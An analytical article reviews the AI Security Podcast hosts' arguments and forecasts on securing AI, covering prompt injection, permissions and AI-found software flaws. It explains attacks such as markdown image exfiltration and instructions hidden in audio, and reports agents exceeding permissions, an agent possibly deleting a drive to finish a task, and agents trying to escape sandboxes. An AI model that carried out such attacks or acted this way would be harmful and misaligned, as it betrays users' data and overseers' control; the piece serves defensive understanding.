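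A week later the show interviewed someone who buys security tools, Heather Ceylan, security chief of the file-storage company Box. She said her team's own AI system was handling the first assessment of 38% of the simplest alerts. She prefers to have her engineers build such tools, at least until vendors can innovate faster than they do.

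## What have Rajan and Sima argued about AI security, and were they right?

Rajan and Sima have been mostly right about the practical problems of securing AI, but much less reliable about how AI would develop. By early 2025 they were arguing that agents would make permissions a central problem, and they still treat prompt injection as unsolved. In January 2026 they forecast that model capabilities would plateau, but the models then improved very quickly.

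Most of their views are recorded only in the unsigned notes on the *AI Security Podcast* page. When the notes credit an opinion to just one host, that host is always Sima. The notes are also promotional and sometimes contain careless errors. In May 2025 they expanded MCP (Model Context Protocol) as "Multi-Cloud Platform", three weeks after the hosts had spent an episode explaining it. An unattributed opinion in the notes is therefore weak evidence of what Rajan thinks.

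### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

Sima told Jeremy Snyder in *Caleb Sima of WhiteRabbit*, an episode of Snyder's Modern Cyber podcast, that prompt injection is the most likely and most damaging threat to AI systems, followed by data poisoning (corrupting the material a model learns from). He and Guy Podjarny spent about fourteen minutes on prompt injection and five on data poisoning in the AI Native Dev Podcast's *Does AI Generate Secure Code*.

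Prompt injection is hard to stop because a language model receives its user's request and the document it is reading as one continuous text. Developers can label the two parts, but the model may still obey a sentence in the document as if the user had typed it. Joseph Thacker, who earns rewards for finding flaws in AI products, listed "markdown image exfiltration" among the problems companies miss when he appeared on the show in April 2025. In that attack, a hidden instruction makes a chatbot add an image to its answer, with private data written into the image's web address. When the victim's browser tries to load the image, it sends the data to the attacker. A month later, Leonard Tang of Haize Labs, which tests AI systems by attacking them, described hiding instructions for a voice assistant in background noise.

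One guest, Sounil Yu, co-founder of the security company Knostic, disagreed with Sima's ranking and called prompt injection a "red herring" in May 2026. He worried more that an agent might delete a hard drive, with no attacker involved, because deletion looked like a way to finish a badly described task. His example was OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people control by text message. Yu said it reads untrusted material and has full power to change the system it runs on. Limiting what an agent can do reduces the damage in both cases, so the disagreement matters less in practice than it sounds.

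The hosts have pressed for such limits since January 2025, when they included identity management and "least privilege" in their security plan for the year. Least privilege means giving each person or program only the access its task requires. A year later, one of their eight predictions for 2026 was the "confused deputy", a program that someone with less authority tricks into misusing its access. Suppose a company's AI assistant can open every personnel file but a junior employee cannot. The employee asks the assistant to summarise the finance team's salaries, and it does. The employee doesn't need to break into anything, because the assistant is authorised to open the files.

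Damian Hasse, security chief of the AI assistant company Moveworks, argued in August 2025 that access control is a deterministic problem. On that view, fixed rules outside the model should decide who sees what, because a model may answer the same question differently each time. Igor Andriushchenko of Lovable applies the same controls to agents as to human developers, so that agents cannot reach the passwords and keys of live systems. He also recommended deny lists, which permit everything except named actions, over the allow lists that security teams usually prefer. That recommendation is hard to reconcile with Graham Neray's argument against simple bans.

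Some outside evidence supports the hosts on permissions. The security newsletter Resilient Cyber cited Cloud Security Alliance research in which 53% of organisations reported agents exceeding their intended permissions. Sima holds a position at the alliance, so the research is not fully independent of him. He has at least been consistent, since the notes to his 2024 interview in SC Media's *AI & Hype & Security (Oh My!) & Hacking AI Bias* already described much of AI security as ordinary work on privacy, access and identity.

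### Easy to build, hard to maintain

In December 2025 the hosts discussed CodeMender, a Google DeepMind agent that finds and patches software flaws by itself, and asked whether security teams should build such tools or buy them. They argued that a prototype was easy to build but a dependable product was "very, very difficult", and that internal projects often failed after 18 months of hidden costs and inconsistent results. They also blamed office incentives, because building an AI tool can win a team more budget and its members a promotion, even if nobody wants to maintain it.

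The following month they predicted an "Age of Zombies", in which companies keep running useful tools that nobody understands after the employees who vibe-coded them leave. Sima made a similar point to Snyder about "app sprawl", in which staff in departments such as HR and finance build their own applications without a proper release process. At a live recording that Rajan hosted in San Francisco, released in May 2026, one story from the audience was about an AI agent that had leaked data through a vibe-coded app.

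Sima's own experience points the other way. By June 2026 he was describing software he had built and deployed without looking at any of its code. One of the January predictions was that vibe coding would replace security vendors, and in March the hosts encouraged companies to build more for themselves. These positions are consistent only if someone looks after what everyone else builds. The hosts proposed a central AI platform team for this, which is realistic for a bank but much less so for a company with two security staff.

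Rajan and Sima's warning about maintenance is still sound. Michael Brown's verdict on the DARPA contest supports it, and according to the notes, using his team's system in a large company costs more than $100,000.

### Familiar attacks, made cheaper

When the hosts went through Anthropic's threat report in October 2025, they thought AI was making existing kinds of attack easier and more professional without necessarily creating new ones, and that the volume might still be low.

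The ten cases fit that reading well. One criminal used AI to work out an extortion strategy. The notes call this "biohacking", almost certainly a mishearing of Anthropic's term "vibe hacking". North Korean IT workers relied on AI to appear competent enough to win and keep jobs at Fortune 500 companies. Other criminals used it to develop ransomware for sale, or to run scams in languages they did not speak. Fraud, extortion and ransomware are old crimes, but AI let these criminals commit them with less skill.

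This was a fair conclusion in October 2025, although Anthropic could describe only the misuse it had detected on its own models. By the following spring, the conclusion needed revising. Google's threat intelligence group concluded with high confidence that attackers had used an AI model to discover and exploit a zero-day, a flaw for which no patch yet exists. The flaw let them get around two-factor authentication, and Resilient Cyber called it the first documented case of its kind. Exploiting an unknown flaw is a familiar method, but here AI had also helped to discover the flaw, which is expert work.

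### Nine out of nine

In December 2025 the hosts graded their predictions for the year and gave themselves nine out of nine. The chapter list in *AI Security Podcast* labels only eight items as part of the report card and marks four of them "Correct" (production systems, SOC automation, red teaming and agentic AI). The ninth may be the claim that prompt injection was still the top risk, which appears among them without the report card label.

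| Prediction, as graded in December 2025 | Nearest match in the January 2025 notes |
|---|---|
| Mature AI production systems would not arrive | "Production-ready innovations" from AI startups |
| SOC automation would be the leading use | SOC automation and its real-world impact |
| AI red teaming (attacking AI systems to test them) would grow | None |
| AI would move into browsers and operating systems | None |
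| Data security would be the winner | Data security "might be the real winner" |
| Countries would restrict where data and services can go | None |
| Agentic AI was overhyped | Agentic AI's role in "transforming security operations" |
| CISOs should not hire "AI engineers" yet | Planning for AI skills in the team |

Only the data security prediction appears in the January notes in nearly the same words. The entry on agentic AI has nearly the opposite meaning. The hosts may have been more sceptical on air than the notes suggest, but anyone who read only the notes would have expected agents to do well.

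The browser prediction was right, as Perplexity and OpenAI both released AI browsers in 2025. The verdict on agents was also reasonable for that year. In March 2025, METR, a group that evaluates AI models, estimated that the best models succeeded half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person about an hour. That is useful but well short of an agent that a company can leave unsupervised. The claim about SOC automation is harder to judge. Phil Venables, a well-placed guest, told the hosts in June 2025 that security operations teams were adopting AI ahead of other security teams, but one person's impression is not enough to establish that ranking.

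A perfect score means little when forecasters grade their own predictions without first saying what would count as a miss. For example, a prediction that AI red teaming would grow in 2025 seems almost certain to have come true.

### The forecasts for 2026

The hosts' first prediction in January 2026 was a "Capability Plateau", in which models would get "better but not different". They also suspected AI providers of keeping prices artificially high to avoid a race to the bottom, and expected the big cloud companies to move from selling AI features to selling platforms for agents. They thought agents would again fall short of the marketing. One cautionary example was an experiment in which Claude ran an office vending machine badly and at one point bought stun guns.

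The plateau did not happen. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks. The change of tasks makes the comparison with the one-hour figure inexact, but the gap is far too large to be a plateau.

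Scores on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test, have risen even more steeply. When the ARC Prize Foundation (March 2026) introduced the test in *ARC-AGI-3*, humans could solve every environment in it and leading models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz (November 2026) in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

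The best defence of the hosts is that they were describing how models feel in everyday use, where a better model still feels like a chatbot. That defence became harder to sustain in April, less than three months later, when they discussed on their show an Anthropic model whose ability to find and exploit software flaws was described in the show notes as "unprecedented".

The prediction about zombie tools is plausible, but it had no number or deadline. The December 2025 finale also included a forecast that the AI bubble would burst in 2026 because valuations were unrealistic, and a suggestion that OpenAI might disappear. OpenAI was still releasing leading models in November 2026, but that doesn't show whether investors have overpaid for it. The notes also don't specify which companies' prices would have to fall, or how far, to count as a burst.

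### Mythos and the speed of patching

The model in the April episode was Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic said the model had found thousands of zero-days across every major operating system and web browser, according to IBM's *Claude Mythos*. Anthropic gave selected partners early access through Project Glasswing. The notes list Palo Alto and CrowdStrike among them and describe a 100-day window for fixing critical flaws before public release. Sima added that early testers were finding dormant intrusions in their own networks, but he was repeating other people's accounts.

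The hosts concluded that the traditional 30-day patch cycle was dead and told CISOs to think in hours. They also said companies must "assume breach", or plan as if an attacker were already inside, and set up honeypots, which are decoy systems used to detect intruders.

One of their main numbers was the Zero Day Clock's estimate of how long attackers take to exploit a flaw. In March they put it at under two days, and a month later at under six hours. A drop that large in one month may be due as much to a different measure or new data as to faster attackers. The Cloud Security Alliance's *The "AI Vulnerability Storm"* (2026) agreed with them that AI was shortening the time to exploitation and exposing the limits of ordinary patching.

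Early evidence on Mythos was mixed. Resilient Cyber reported that the security firm VulnCheck could tie only one CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of software flaws, directly to Glasswing. But Mozilla shipped a version of Firefox with 271 fixes for bugs that Mythos had found. Both figures can be true because a bug fix does not always get its own CVE, and a CVE may not credit the tool that found the flaw. The security company Semgrep tested whether open-source models could match Mythos and found that discovering a flaw is far harder than confirming one. The hosts also discussed the idea that small models can do much the same job, and Semgrep's finding counts against it.

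*Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (Clubic, November 2026) reported VulnCheck's count of more than 100,000 flaws so far that year, with AI behind most of the increase. Attackers were still exploiting only about 1.4% of them. That is roughly 1,400 flaws, about twice as many as the year before, so the hosts were right that defenders face more urgent work. But a company that tried to install every patch within hours would spend nearly all its effort on flaws that nobody attacks, and would risk breaking its own systems. It makes more sense to patch the likely targets first. Anthropic endorsed EPSS, a system that estimates how likely attackers are to exploit a given flaw.

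Fixing flaws is an even bigger bottleneck. VulnCheck reviewed Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found with AI and counted 217 marked fixed and 4,866 more reported to maintainers, a repair rate of about 4%, according to Infosecurity Magazine (November 2026) in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. The advice on honeypots and assuming a breach is therefore more useful than the advice on speed, because customers cannot install patches that have not been written. In *Mythos Memory Loss and the Part InfoSec Keeps Missing*, the consultancy TrustedSec accepted that Mythos was very good at finding bugs but did not think most defenders should drop everything because of it.

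The episode's boldest forecast, according to the notes, was that 60% of "legacy" security vendors might not survive. In the chapter title, the forecast is that 60% of all security vendors will go away. The notes give no method or deadline and do not attribute the figure to either host. Six weeks earlier, security stocks had fallen 8% after Anthropic announced a tool for finding and fixing flaws in code. The hosts called the drop an overreaction and thought CrowdStrike's position was safe.

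Sima returned to the subject in June, predicting that a "forest fire" would wipe out bloated security startups. He expected the survivors to have something hard to copy, such as hardware, a network of customers whose data improves the product, or expertise in complicated regulation. This is a better argument than the 60% figure because he gives a reason some companies would last. A year with twice as many recorded flaws also creates plenty of work for vendors that can help fix them.

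### Regulation and catastrophic risk

Sima gave his clearest recorded view on AI safety in the wider sense in early 2024, in AI Security Podcast's *Where is the Balance Between AI Innovation and Security?* (2024). He questioned the direction of safety mechanisms and warned that overregulation could hold back innovation and limit what AI can do. The guest, Daniel Miessler, thought people should accept that AI was coming and learn to live with it. They also discussed uncensored models, which lack the usual refusals. Those refusals matter in practice to security researchers, because a request to analyse malware can look much like a request to write it. The hosts returned to this ambiguity when they discussed Anthropic's threat report.

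Mythos is a harder case for anyone wary of restrictions. Holding the model back gives defenders time to fix flaws before attackers have the same tool, but it also lets one company choose who gets protected first. The hosts debated whether Anthropic had picked the right partners and whether it should release Mythos at all, but the notes don't record what either concluded. Resilient Cyber relayed a New York Times report that Mythos had prompted the White House to consider vetting AI models before release.

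Rajan has no recorded view on misaligned AI (systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend) or on whether AI could cause a catastrophe. The show has come closest to the subject through its guests. In the May 2026 interview, Yu said agents will keep trying to escape the sandboxes meant to contain them, and that coding agents were already building better versions of themselves. He presented both as problems for company security teams.
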